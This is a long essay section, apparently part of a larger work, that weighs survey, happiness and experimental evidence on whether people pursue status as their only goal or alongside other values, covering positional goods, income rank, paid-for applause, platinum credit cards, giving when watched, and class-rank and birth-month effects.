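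Insurance is hard for the single-drive account to explain for another reason. Hardly anyone knows how well a neighbour is insured, so generous cover can't earn much admiration, yet its g was well above 0. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that people would feel less secure with the same cover if they knew that most others had more. This is concern with relative position, not status, and some of the concern with relative income may be of the same kind. They also point out that the survey made insurance as visible as cars by stating what everyone had, so the g for insurance is probably lower in ordinary life.

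The students were split in a way the averages don't show. In the income questions, 44 per cent of those who answered consistently had a g below 0.125, and 31 per cent chose the second society every time. Only about 10 per cent had a g between 0.25 and 0.5, so few students were close to the mean.

In their last choice, the 31 per cent preferred an income of 200,000 colones where the average was 240,000 to an income of 300,000 where the average was 360,000. This was a strange choice, because the grandchild earns five-sixths of the average in both societies. These students gave up a third of the income to narrow the gap by 20,000 colones. A defender could say that the single-drive account is true of them, and perhaps some of them do mind the gap that much. Alpizar and colleagues also suggest that some students used a simple rule to save effort, or answered in a way that suited how they like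 to see themselves.

### Other samples and other methods

Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*, put questions of this kind to a random sample of Swedes. On average, income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety were not. In an earlier version, Martinsson, Johansson-Stenman and Carlsson (2003) suggested that leisure and car safety may not be positional at all.

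The largest of these surveys, *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024), covered 1,552 people in Germany. It found that 32.8 per cent would rather have 3,000 euros a month where others received 2,000 than 4,000 where others received 6,000. Choosing the 3,000 euros requires a g above 0.25, a lower threshold than in the 1998 question, but fewer people passed it. One reason may be that the Germans could also answer that they had no preference. For leisure, 25.3 per cent chose to be ahead of others. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead than chose the larger amount, and parents may have been thinking of school places rather than respect when they answered.

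Behringer and colleagues also checked whether the question measures what it is meant to measure. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead for every item except debt, although for leisure the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for satisfaction with free time and other attitudes.

In a separate experiment, Akay and others found a low degree of positional concern whichever group people compared themselves with. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* provides another estimate from experiments in which people divide money. It covers 85 estimates from 26 articles, all based on a model in which people dislike being behind someone else (envy) and also dislike being ahead (guilt). The mean for envy is 0.426, so a person who is behind loses 0.426 units of satisfaction for each dollar of the gap. Her satisfaction is then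 1.426 times her own money minus 0.426 times the other person's, which is equivalent to a g of about 0.30. Guilt is hard to explain if status is the only drive, since someone who wanted only to outrank others should enjoy being ahead. A later version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, reports large differences between studies and between people, but no compelling evidence of publication bias.

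People who answer questions about imaginary societies don't have to live in them. They may understate their wish to be ahead because it sounds vain, although asking about a grandchild probably makes it less embarrassing to admit. The format could also exaggerate the wish, because it shows the average income next to the person's own, while in real life most people have only a vague idea of what others earn.

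Evidence from behaviour is rarer. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) reports that professional athletes performed worse as their pay fell further below the average. The effect was larger in high-performing teams. But clubs do not set salaries at random, and a club may hold down the pay of a player it expects to decline.

Migration seems to be evidence that people care about more than relative standing. Friedman observes in *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference* that moving from a poor country to a rich one usually lowers a person's relative position, and that far more people seem to move that way than the reverse, though he admits he has no data. Suppose someone earns $5,000 in a country where that is the average and could earn $20,000 in one where the average is $50,000. By the gap formula, she should move only if her g is below a third. That assumes she compares herself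 with her new neighbours. If she still compares herself with her cousins at home, and sends them money, moving improves her position as well as her income, and even a pure status-seeker would go.

### Income and satisfaction with life

People can be wrong about what would make them content, let alone what would make their grandchildren content. An old argument that only relative wealth matters therefore starts from how happy people say they are. The economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people within a country are happier, but that a country's average happiness stayed about the same as its average income rose. One would expect this if only relative wealth mattered (g = 1). Alpizar and colleagues note that critics replied that people may judge their happiness against a norm that rises with income. If so, someone who answers "very happy" in a rich society would be happier than someone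 who gives the same answer in a poor one.

*Money and happiness* (Boyce, Brown and Moore, 2010) argued that a person's life satisfaction depends on the rank of her income within a comparison group. On this view, it makes no difference to someone earning $20,000 whether the two people above her earn $30,000 and $40,000 or $40,000 and $50,000. Boyce and colleagues found that rank predicted life satisfaction, while absolute income and the income of a reference group had no effect. If they are right, a pay rise makes a person more satisfied only if it moves her past somebody else, who then becomes less satisfied.

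Within one country, it is hard to separate the effect of income rank on well-being from the effect of income itself, because people with higher incomes nearly always have higher ranks. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.97 between the two. To separate them, the study pooled Gallup World Poll answers from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Someone with a middle income in a rich country has the same rank as someone with a middle income in a poor country but far more money, so pooling lowered the correlation to 0.50.

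In an analysis that included both rank and absolute income, people at the top of their country's ranking rated their lives 0.97 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale than people at the bottom. Doubling absolute income at the same rank was associated with a gain of about 0.05 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Rank also predicted more enjoyment and laughter and less sadness and worry, while absolute income did not.

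This is the best evidence that wealth matters mainly for standing, but it depends on what the analysis holds constant. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues adjusted for each country's health spending, unemployment, urbanisation, inequality and redistribution. If everyone's income rose, health spending would normally rise too, so the adjustment removes part of the benefit of a shared rise. Without the country-level adjustments, absolute income had a significant effect. They think this effect reflected public services and general development rather than what people could buy. That may be right, but the benefits of public services, such as better hospitals, are not a form of rank.

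Income rank within a country also cannot explain why average life ratings differ between countries, because the average rank is one half in every country. People in the richest quarter of countries rate their lives about two points higher on average than people in the poorest quarter. Some of that gap may come from good government or from comparisons with people abroad. On its own, absolute income accounted for 12 per cent of the differences between individuals in life evaluation, and rank for less than 3 per cent.

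The result also depended on how the researchers measured income. When they adjusted it for household size, rank was no longer significantly associated with well-being. They suggest that people compare the incomes they can see and talk about, which are unadjusted. That would make sense if rank affects well-being through respect, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

Differences between countries fit a status account better. The gap between the bottom and the top of the income ranking was 1.86 points in the most materialistic countries and 0.61 in the least. It was 0.34 in the countries where people volunteered and helped strangers most, and 1.69 where they did so least. One would expect this pattern if some societies admire the rich and others admire people who help. However, the materialism index measures how far people put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression,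 not how much they admire wealth. The gap may be larger in materialistic countries because a low income frightens people more where security is their main concern.

Well-being is linked about as closely to income as to where people think they rank. *The Association Between Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status and Subjective Well-Being* (Tan, Kraus and colleagues, 2020) combined 357 studies with about 2.35 million participants. Well-being correlated at 0.23 with income and at 0.22 with the rung people chose for themselves on a ladder of money, education and jobs, so each accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in well-being. If rank were all that mattered, the ladder should have correlated more strongly with well-being than income did, especially as cheerful people may rate both their position and their lives more highly.

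Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues warn that their estimates do not establish causes, and the same is true of most studies in this area. Happy people may earn more because they are happy. Lotteries remove that problem by handing out money by chance, but a winner gains rank along with the money. To separate the two, an experimenter could give the same sum to every household in some randomly chosen villages and nothing to the others. Ranks within each village would stay the same, so any gain in satisfaction would come from the money itself or from being richer than neighboring villages.

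### Respect among peers

Income rank is at best an indirect measure of status, since the rich are not always admired. *The Local-Ladder Effect* (2012), by Cameron Anderson, Michael Kraus and others, studied respect more directly. Across four studies, the respect and admiration people had in face-to-face groups, such as friends or colleagues, predicted their well-being more strongly than their socioeconomic status did.

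Two of these studies give better evidence about causes than a survey can. In the first, an experiment, participants compared themselves with either the most or the least respected people in their own groups. Those who felt more respected after the comparison reported greater well-being. Because the researchers assigned the comparisons, this suggests that feeling more respected improved well-being, though the experiment tested only a brief change in how people saw themselves. The second study followed business students past graduation, when they left one set of peers for another, and found that their well-being changed along with their standing. A cheerful temperament can't explain that change, since it would stay the same from school to work, but students who became happier for some other reason might have gained respect as a result.

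In *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* (2021), Nikhila Mahadevan, Aiden Gregg and Constantine Sedikides similarly found that respect and admiration predicted self-esteem better than socioeconomic status did.

These findings support the claim that status matters to people, but they make it harder to explain the pursuit of wealth by status alone. If respect from colleagues adds more to people's happiness than being rich, someone who wanted only respect would often do better to help a colleague than to work late for a bonus. A defender of the status account can say that people misjudge how much respect money will bring. The many-values and mixed accounts explain the pursuit of wealth more simply, by saying that people also want what the money buys.

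### Whether happiness is a goal or a gauge

If respect makes people happy, they might want respect for the sake of happiness. But happiness might also be only a gauge of status, in which case it would be a mistake to list it as a separate value. A driver watches the fuel gauge because she wants fuel, and moving the needle to full without adding fuel would not give her what she wants.

According to hierometer theory, which Mahadevan and colleagues developed, self-esteem is a gauge of this kind, rising and falling with a person's status and adjusting her behaviour to suit it. People who feel highly regarded become more assertive, while others give way more readily, which spares them contests they would probably lose. According to the psychologist Mark Leary's older sociometer theory, self-esteem instead tracks how far others accept a person. When Mahadevan and colleagues compared the two theories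 in 2019, they found that self-esteem tracked both status and inclusion, so it is not a pure gauge of status.

Happiness is broader than self-esteem. A widow may be as proud of her career as ever, and as admired for it, but still be miserable. To show that happiness depends on more than status, researchers would have to find things that change a person's happiness without changing how much others respect them.

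The figures from Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. Among people with the same income and income rank, those without health problems rated their lives 0.55 points higher than those with them, which is more than half the difference in ratings between the bottom and the top of the income ranking. People living with a partner rated theirs 0.24 points higher than single people did. Unemployed people rated theirs 0.58 points lower than full-time employees did, but people often lose respect when they lose a job, so that figure could support either side.

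The narrower status claim exempts health as a basic need, so the figure for partners matters more. But that figure is not decisive, because a partner can provide admiration as well as company. A better study would measure respect among peers, as Anderson and his colleagues did, and check whether friendship or an absorbing hobby that nobody else sees still predicts happiness among equally respected people.

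People's choices could also show whether they want happiness for itself. Suppose a surgeon can take a prestigious post that she knows would make her miserable or an obscure one that she would enjoy. If happiness only measured status, she could hardly face this choice, because she would enjoy the prestigious post more. Taking the obscure post would show that she wants something besides status, while taking the prestigious one would show that she does not want status merely because it makes her happy.

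## Experiments that hide behaviour or offer status alone

A good post usually brings the surgeon both respect and interesting work, so taking it reveals little about which she wanted. Experimenters can separate the two.

Suppose a man goes to the library every Thursday and says he goes to read, but his friends suspect he goes to see the librarian. They could wait until she moves to another branch and check whether he keeps going. They could also invite him and the librarian to dinner on Thursdays, giving him a better way to see her. If either change ends his visits, reading was probably an excuse.

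If he goes half as often after she leaves, he probably wanted both. But she may also have been the only person who could find him the books he liked, so her leaving would also have made reading harder. Experiments on status have the same problem, because an audience can offer help, company or punishment as well as admiration.

Some experiments offer people status with no other benefit, to test whether they want it for its own sake. Others hide people's behaviour from those who might reward it with status, which tests whether they want much else when what they do can't earn them status.

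### Paying for applause

In *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004), Huberman, Loch and Önçüler offered people a mark of rank that had no other use. In an early version of the study, at the University of Pennsylvania, each student in a group of four received 30 cards and sent some of them to the experimenter, who mixed the group's cards and drew one. Whoever had sent that card won the first round. The experimenter then mixed the winner's remaining cards with enough blanks to make 30 and drew again. The winner received $20 if the card drawn was one of her own. Sending more cards therefore improved a student's chance of winning the first round but reduced her chance of then winning the money.

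Thirty-six students played a version of the game in which the experimenter announced the first-round winner and encouraged the others to congratulate him or her. Another 44 played without this ceremony. Students sent an average of 17.72 cards with the ceremony and 16.09 without it.

Under the rules, four players who cared only about money should each send about 13 cards. If each player sends 16.09 cards, each can expect to win about $2.32. At 17.72 cards each, that falls to about $2.05. The applause therefore cost the average student about 27 cents. It could not help anyone later, because the players separated after the game. Huberman and colleagues conclude that people value status as an end in itself.

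This was a weak form of status, however, because few people admire someone for a lucky draw and the experimenter had asked for the congratulations. Announcing the winner may also have made the first round seem more important, so some students may have sent extra cards because they thought that was the point of the game.

The whole increase came from the men, who sent 16.68 cards without applause and 19.70 with it. The women sent 15.31 and 15.25. Three of the five men who won applause said it was nice, while one of the four women said she was a bit embarrassed. Women may have more reason to avoid appearing to want status. Choi and Anderson found that people who seemed to want status tended to receive less of it, and the link was stronger for women (−0.25) than for men (−0.09). But that explains the women's choices only if winning a random draw makes someone seem to want status.

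The published study extended the experiment to five national cultures, and people gave up money for status in all of them. They did so more in cultures with a higher power distance index, which measures how much people accept unequal power. Five cultures are too few to establish that relationship, but the basic result does not seem limited to American students.

### Paying for a platinum card

The students risked only small amounts of money in an artificial game. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) worked with an Indonesian bank whose platinum credit card normally required an annual income of about $35,500. Only a tenth of its card customers qualified. The bank telephoned 835 holders of its gold card and offered them the platinum card's credit limit, airport lounge access and other benefits for an extra $26 a year. Some were offered these benefits on a card that looked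 just like their old one, and others on a dark purple card marked "Platinum".

Customers accepted 13.7 per cent of the offers for the ordinary-looking card and 21.0 per cent of the offers for the platinum one. The bank told both groups that it had chosen them at random, so receiving an offer was not a compliment. It told a third group that they were getting the platinum offer because they were among its top customers, and 23.0 per cent of them accepted, which is not reliably different from 21.0 per cent.

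Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether customers had turned down the plain card because they distrusted the offer or felt insulted. In a follow-up survey of those who had declined it, 1 per cent doubted that the benefits would be the same, and nobody reported being offended.

Some customers might simply have liked the purple design, so a second experiment gave all customers the same description of the card. It offered 93 platinum customers a new "diamond" card with the same benefits as platinum and a slightly higher fee. The caller told some of them that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum, so people who earned less than them could now get a platinum card. Of the customers told this, 40.5 per cent accepted the offer, compared with 21.6 per cent of the others. The sample was small, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if the information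 had no effect.

Records of 2,492 other customers suggest that people use the platinum card to impress others. Restaurants, bars and similar places accounted for about 17.5 per cent of transactions among platinum customers with the lowest credit limit, compared with 11.4 per cent among gold customers with the highest. A higher limit on the same type of card made no such difference. A survey found that platinum customers did not eat out noticeably more often, and that 48 per cent of them had another card that offered cash back. Those customers seem to have given up small amounts of money to pay with the platinum card. But the bank did not assign these cards at random, so people who care more about status may have been more likely to get a platinum one.

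A platinum card is a less pure mark of status than applause is, because a waiter or business contact who notices it may later treat its owner better. But the customers were spending their own money in ordinary life. Together, the two experiments make a good case that many people want status for its own sake.

The results do not suggest that people want little besides status. At $26 a year, nearly four in five customers refused the platinum card, though many of them may have had little use for a credit card. Since 13.7 per cent of customers would pay for the benefits alone, about two-thirds of the demand for the card probably did not depend on its appearance, even though it was designed to display wealth.

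### When people already feel proud

Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether pride could take the place of status. They asked 405 people online to write about either something that had made them proud or the last film they had seen. Participants then chose between gift certificates for Armani, a luxury brand, and Old Navy, a cheaper one, knowing that they might win the one they chose. Among those who had written about a film, 15.2 per cent chose $400 at Armani over $500 at Old Navy, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had written about a proud moment. When both certificates were worth $500, about 30 per cent of the film group and about 22 per cent of the pride group chose Armani.

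This result complicates the case for status as a terminal value. If people bought luxury clothes to feel good about themselves, status would be partly a means to self-esteem. But if self-esteem tracks status, as hierometer theory claims, the writing task may only have made people feel they already had enough status, and they could still want status for its own sake.

The evidence is too weak to decide between these explanations. The writing task raised self-esteem by only 0.17 standard deviations, and among those who wrote about films, people with higher self-esteem were no less interested in Armani. Bursztyn and colleagues also acknowledge that the task could have affected self-control or clarity of thought. A similar experiment with the bank's customers found an effect in the same direction, but with 167 people it was too small to give a precise estimate.

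### Generosity with and without an audience

Most research on hidden behaviour concerns generosity. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. It compared people whose behaviour others could observe, or seemed able to observe, with a control group. The studies covered donations of money and blood, volunteering, voting and games in which players share money.

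Observed people were more generous, but the correlation was only 0.141 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175). If researchers watched half of the participants in a study, and half of all participants gave something, a correlation of this size would mean that about 57 of every 100 observed people gave, compared with 43 of every 100 unobserved people. About three-quarters as many people would therefore give without an audience as with one.

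This probably understates the effect of complete secrecy. In some experiments the researcher could still see what people in the control group did, and in others the "observer" was only a picture of eyes. Bradley and colleagues found larger effects when people were present to watch than when participants only had a sense of being watched, and also when participants expected their choices to influence how others would treat them later in the experiment. The second result suggests that some people give in public because a good reputation is useful, which is a different motive from wanting admiration for its own sake.

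Newer experiments give more reason to doubt that being watched always matters. Lange, Brick and Dewitte (2020), in *Green when seen?*, had participants choose repeatedly between finishing a laboratory session sooner and wasting less electricity on a bank of lights. The observers were real, but the researchers found no support for the idea that people would save more electricity when watched. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data, so a disappointing result could not prevent publication. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, failed to replicate the finding that pictures of eyes make people more generous. These two studies do not cancel out the average of 134 results, but they suggest that the effect depends heavily on the situation.

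### The flyer on the door

An audience can also make people give when they would rather not. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers from door to door. Some households found a flyer on the doorknob saying when the fundraiser would come, so they could choose whether to be in. Some flyers added a "Do Not Disturb" box. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States* lists 3,166 households with no flyer, 3,432 with the plain flyer and 1,070 with the box.

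People who enjoy being seen to give should welcome the flyer's warning and answer the door more often. In an earlier version of the paper, List and DellaVigna (2012) report that the flyer instead reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10 to 25 per cent. The flyer with the box reduced giving by 30 per cent, mainly by eliminating gifts under $10.

The small gifts make sense if some people give to avoid an awkward refusal. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that saying no to a fundraiser is as unpleasant as losing $3.80 when the charity is local to the state and $1.40 when it is not. If a $3 gift will satisfy the local fundraiser, someone who cares nothing for the charity would rather give it than refuse. If she can tick a box to avoid the visit, she will do that instead. The researchers calculate that the visits left households worse off on average.

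On average, these households avoided the visit, although a status-seeker should have seen it as a chance to look generous for little money. They seem to have wanted to escape disapproval more than to gain admiration. A defender of the single-drive account could reply that they were protecting their status, since a person who refuses looks stingy, and that is probably true of some of them.

Most of the giving continued even when people could easily have avoided it, which suggests that many donors wanted to give, although the fundraiser was still there to thank them. A charity's letter has less of an audience because the recipient can throw it away unseen. In a post for Oxford University Press (2012), DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that their results probably extend to telephone appeals and charity banquets but explain less about postal appeals.

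### Helping when no one will know

Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986), in *Social evaluation and the empathy-altruism hypothesis*, came closer to removing the audience. Batson had argued that people who feel empathy for someone in need want to help for that person's sake. Critics suggested that they may only want to avoid looking callous. To test this, the researchers told participants about a lonely young woman and gave them a chance to volunteer to spend time with her. Some participants believed that nobody, including the woman, would ever know if they declined.

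Participants who felt more empathy offered more help, even when they could refuse in secret. If empathy worked only by making people fear a bad reputation, its effect should have disappeared. The samples were small by current standards, which weakens this evidence.

The secrecy also protected only those who refused. A participant who volunteered would meet the woman and could expect her to be grateful, so the experiment tests the fear of blame better than the hope of thanks. Telling volunteers that somebody else has already become her friend could separate concern for her from the hope of thanks. They should be pleased if they wanted her to be less lonely and disappointed if they wanted her gratitude.

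### People who prefer a lower rank

People sometimes turn down status even when it is free, which a person who wants only status should not do. Anderson, Willer and colleagues (2012) found this in the five studies of *The Origins of Deference*, which separated the desire for respect from the desire for high rank. They concluded that people may all want a great deal of respect but differ widely in how high they want to rank in a group, and that many prefer a middle or low position.

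People preferred a lower rank when they thought they had less to offer the group. The main reason seemed to be that they believed the others expected this of them, and they conformed.

The single-drive account can explain much of this, because turning down rank can be a good way to keep or even gain status. Suppose a new member of an orchestra thinks she is its weakest violinist. If she takes the leader's chair, the other players will resent her, so she may keep more of their respect by sitting at the back. Choi and Anderson mention that in some traditional societies, including the Navajo and the Zuni, people who seem to want status strongly cannot hold positions of authority.

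But researchers could test this explanation. It predicts that the violinist would agree to lead if her colleagues unanimously asked her to and she believed they would admire her for it. If she still preferred the back row because she liked playing without responsibility, status would not explain her choice. *The Origins of Deference* shows that wanting respect is different from wanting rank, but it does not show that people turn down respect. The distinction matters because much casual talk about status treats the two as the same.

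### An audience in the head

Defenders of the single-drive account can object to all the evidence on hidden behaviour because a participant may imagine what someone she admires would think of her even when no one is watching. If imagined approval is rewarding, as proposed in the theory of Approval Reward, a secret gift can be a form of status-seeking.

The reply explains why people rehearse conversations with rivals they will never meet again and feel ashamed of things that nobody saw. It also explains why a man alone on a mountain path might pick up a stranger's litter and think how decent he is. The experiment with gift certificates gives the reply some support, because remembering a proud moment seemed to partly satisfy the desire that luxury clothes satisfy. But the participants knew that a researcher might read what they wrote.

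Imagined approval is supposed to be weaker than real approval, which makes the reply testable. Suppose it is worth a fifth as much. In the tennis player's home town, an hour of tennis earns 3 units of esteem, accounting 2 and friendship 1, so in private they would bring her 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 units. If an hour of rest is worth 0.5, she will practise tennis alone but not accounting. More generally, people should spend their private time on the pursuits that the people they admire think most highly of. Someone who spends her evenings studying beetles, although everyone she admires finds them dull, would be evidence against this version of the account.

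The results on generosity are also hard to explain by imagined approval alone. In the example based on Bradley and colleagues' average, 43 people gave without an audience for every 57 who gave with one. If imagined approval produced all 43 gifts, it must have been enough to sustain about three-quarters of the giving by itself. It could still be much weaker than real approval, because even a small reward may persuade someone to give a small amount. Researchers could test this by making the gift more expensive. If approval is the only motive and imagined approval is weak, private giving should drop sharply at a much lower price than public giving does.

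The mixed account also predicts that people who care unusually little about approval will often spend more time on private pursuits. Suppose tennis earns 3 units of esteem and beetles none, and a mixed player gives tennis a personal weight of 1 and beetles a weight of 2. If she cares about esteem to a normal degree, tennis scores 4 and beetles 2, so she chooses tennis. If she cares only a quarter as much, tennis scores 1.75 and she chooses beetles.

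The single-drive account predicts the opposite. If imagined approval worth 0.6 units is all that keeps someone looking for beetles, a person with a quarter of the normal sensitivity gets only 0.15 units from it and would rather rest. The same goes for most other private pursuits. To test this, researchers would need to measure sensitivity separately, perhaps by how much each person's behaviour changes when others are watching. They could then record how much time the same people spend on hobbies they never mention to anyone. I expect the mixed account would do better, but none of the experiments described here tests this.

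A defender of the single-drive account can avoid these predictions by inferring imagined approval from the behaviour it is meant to explain. If a woman keeps collecting beetles in secret, the defender can say that she must be imagining someone who admires her for it, and that if she cannot name anyone, she must be doing so unconsciously. No private behaviour could then count against the single-drive account, but its predictions about what people will do would also no longer differ from those of the many-values account.

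Yudkowsky's test of offering a better route to the supposed goal also applies here. If the beetle collector wants only imagined approval, she could lie on the sofa and imagine winning a Nobel Prize, which would be easier than searching a wet field. A defender of the status theory can answer that a daydream brings little pride because she knows she hasn't earned it. That is plausible, but it means that the reward depends on what she actually does and whether it meets a standard she accepts, even when nobody else will judge it. The more the reward depends on these things, the harder it is to distinguish the drive for status from a desire to do the thing well for its own sake.

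### Hobbies, learning and friendship

Generosity is a favourable case for the status account. A giver usually gives something up, and people admire generosity partly for that reason. Someone who does not care about a charity has little reason to donate except what others will think of her. Most hobbies are enjoyable in themselves, so people might be more likely to keep up a hobby than to donate when nobody else will know. This is a guess, and the experiments on giving can neither confirm it nor show whether friendship and curiosity are largely status-seeking.

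Hobbies would be fairly easy to study. Many runners use an app that shares their runs with friends. With the runners' consent, researchers could switch off sharing for a randomly chosen half and use phone sensors to measure how much each group ran over the next year. If the half without an audience stopped running, that would considerably support the status account. But running also improves health, so a less useful hobby, such as solving crosswords, would be a better test.

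To test whether people value learning apart from status, researchers could offer a course in astronomy and promise half the participants that nobody would see their results or know they had taken part. Participants would have to believe the promise, and the researchers would need to measure study time without identifying anyone. The subject should also be unlikely to help with a job or come up in conversation, because knowledge gained in secret can still impress people later.

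Friendship is harder to test by hiding behaviour, because an experimenter can hide a friendship from everyone except the friend, whose affection and respect are part of what the friendship provides. It may be more practical to offer people more admiration elsewhere. They could choose between an evening with an old friend who takes them for granted and an evening with strangers who have read and admired their work. Someone who wanted only status should choose the strangers nearly every time, at least if the old friend's opinion of her is already settled.

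## Whether people come to value what they are good at

If people seek status wherever they can get it, they should take up whatever lets them stand out, come to care about it, and lose interest when others overtake them. A child who happens to read better than her classmates, for example, should become a keen reader.

People often like what they are good at, but they also practise what they like and get better at it. To find out whether standing out changes what people pursue, researchers need to study people who stand out by luck.

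### Pupils who ranked higher by chance

Children have this kind of luck in primary school, where their rank depends on who else is in the class. *Top of the Class* (Murphy and Weinhardt, 2019) studied the records of almost 2.3 million pupils from 14,500 English primary schools. The pupils took national tests in English, maths and science at ages 11 and 14, and more exams at 16. The study ranked pupils within their school's year group by their scores at 11, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Half of the schools had 27 or fewer children in a year group, so this was usually a rank within one class.

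Pupils with equal scores may not be equally able, because a good teacher can temporarily raise the scores of a whole class. The researchers therefore compared pupils who were equally far from their class average. Suppose two classes of five both average 50. The scores are 30, 45, 50, 60 and 65 in one class and 10, 55, 60, 62 and 63 in the other. A child who scores 60 is ten points above average in either class, but she ranks second in the first class and third in the other.

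Among pupils with the same score at 11, those at the top of their class came about 7.9 percentile places higher in the national tests at 14 than those at the bottom. The difference was still 4.6 places when Murphy and Weinhardt compared each pupil's three subjects with one another, which rules out explanations such as ambitious parents or a generally competitive temperament. Pupils therefore improved most in the subjects in which they had happened to stand out.

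Rank also affected what pupils chose to study. Those who stay at school after 16 typically take three subjects, called A-levels, from about 40. Being top of the primary class in a subject, rather than in the middle, made a pupil almost 20 per cent more likely to choose it. If 10 in 100 pupils from the middle of the class would take maths, almost 12 in 100 from the top would. A high rank in maths or science also made pupils less likely to choose English. The single-drive account predicts these effects, but a change from 10 to almost 12 in 100 leaves most of the variation in pupils' choices unexplained.

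Other researchers have found similar effects. FFT Education Datalab's *The effect of rank position at primary school on secondary school outcomes* (2020) describes a rougher analysis of English pupils who finished primary school in 2013. Those in the top tenth of their own school later did 0.16 of a grade better per subject than other pupils with equal attainment. *Beyond Test Scores* (2025) reports that moving up four places within a school year group improved children's scores in the 11-plus, the exam for entry to selective British secondary schools, by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation, with separately measured cognitive skills held constant. Dadgar's *The effect of ordinal rank in school on educational achievement and income* (2025) lists studies that link low class rank to lower income in the mid-twenties, worse mental health and differences in family life. The effect on school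 results therefore seems fairly well established, but its cause is much less certain.

### What an old rank can still do

By age 14, the English pupils could gain little admiration from their primary-school rank, because on average 87 per cent of the other pupils in their secondary school year were new to them. About 451,000 pupils had no old classmates at all, and the effect was no smaller for them.

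Suppose two girls with the same maths score enter the same secondary school, one from the top of a weak class and the other from the middle of a strong one. They now have the same standing in maths, so if they wanted only admiration, they should find the subject equally attractive. But the girl from the weak class tends to do better. Her earlier success seems to have changed her in a way that lasted after the admiration stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep looking for the best available source of esteem.

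A survey of 11,558 of the pupils suggests that part of the change was in confidence. At 14, they rated how good they were at each subject on a five-point scale. Those who had been at the top of their primary class rated themselves about 0.2 points higher than those with equal attainment who had been at the bottom. Murphy and Weinhardt considered two ways confidence might improve results. Pupils might use their rank to judge which subjects they had a talent for and work harder at those, or confidence might make the work feel easier.

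To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at pupils whose class rank was misleading. A child might be ahead of 90 per cent of her class in English but only 60 per cent of pupils nationally. If she judges her talent by her class, she will spend too much time on English and lose more marks in other subjects than she gains in English. Pupils with misleading ranks should then have lower average results. The researchers found no such loss and concluded that learning about ability was unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the test may not be very sensitive, because a pupil whose division of time is already close to the best one would lose only slightly more marks than she gained by moving an hour from maths to English.

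Neither explanation requires a desire for status, and the pupils in Murphy and Weinhardt's model want only good grades. The pupils' confidence may still have come from being admired, for example if a nine-year-old enjoyed her classmates' respect for her skill at sums. In the survey, pupils reported how good they were at a subject, not how much they liked it, so their answers can't show whether they came to value maths or only expected to do well in it.

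There is less evidence on whether people lose interest when others outdo them. Murphy and Weinhardt cite a 2006 study by Cullen and others of pupils who won school places by lottery. The winners joined higher-achieving classmates, had much lower class ranks as a result, and were more likely to drop out. The lottery makes this good evidence that the new schools caused some pupils to drop out. But the work may also have been harder, and pupils who couldn't follow the lessons might have dropped out whether or not they cared about being admired.

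### Birth months in youth tennis

Some children have an arbitrary advantage in tennis that lasts for years. Junior players usually compete with others born in the same calendar year, so a child born in January may face opponents almost a year younger. At ten, the older child can be considerably taller and stronger. If children stick with activities in which they outperform their peers, players born late in the year should gradually drop out while those born early keep playing.

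*Relative Age Effect in Young Competitive Tennis Players* (Söğüt, Biber and colleagues, 2023) examined the birth dates of all 29,150 licensed players aged 10 to 17 in Turkey, of whom 3,463 had a national ranking. Nearly 70 per cent of the players in the top ten for their age and sex were born in the first half of the year, compared with about 54 per cent of licensed players. The advantage of being born early in the year seems real but uneven, because with boys and girls combined, ranked players' birth dates differed reliably from those of licensed players only at ages 10 and 11.

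Their figures also allow a rough check on who stays in the sport.

| Age | Population | Licensed players | Ranked players | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 16.9 | 15 |
| 11 | 23.3 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 12 | 22.8 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 15 |
| 13 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 18 |
| 14 | 22.6 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 14 |
| 15 | 21.9 | 19.6 | 22.3 | 21 |
| 16 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 21.3 | 27 |
| 17 | 21.0 | 19.9 | 21.3 | 25 |

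*Percentage of each group born between October and December, from the counts by Söğüt and colleagues. The top 50 combines the best 50 boys and the best 50 girls.*

At 11, children born in the last quarter of the year are about 16 per cent less common among licensed tennis players than in the population, but at 17 they are only about 5 per cent less common. If the youngest children in each year left because others kept beating them, the gap should widen with age. It is already there at the youngest ages, which suggests that relative age affects who takes up competitive tennis more than who gives it up.

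By ages 16 and 17, the youngest players are slightly over-represented in the top 50, though the numbers are small enough that this could be chance. Some of them had presumably kept playing through several years of losing to bigger children, when tennis brought them the least admiration.

However, these are different children at each age. New players join throughout, and some licence holders may not play much. A better study would follow individual children from their first lesson and record when each one stopped.

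Researchers have also found birth-month effects in Swedish, German, British and Dutch junior tennis, but results for girls differ between studies. *Association of birthdate with success of nationally ranked junior tennis players* (1999) reports an effect among American boys in the under-14 and under-16 divisions but no significant effect among girls. In the Swedish study, the effect was stronger among girls than among boys.

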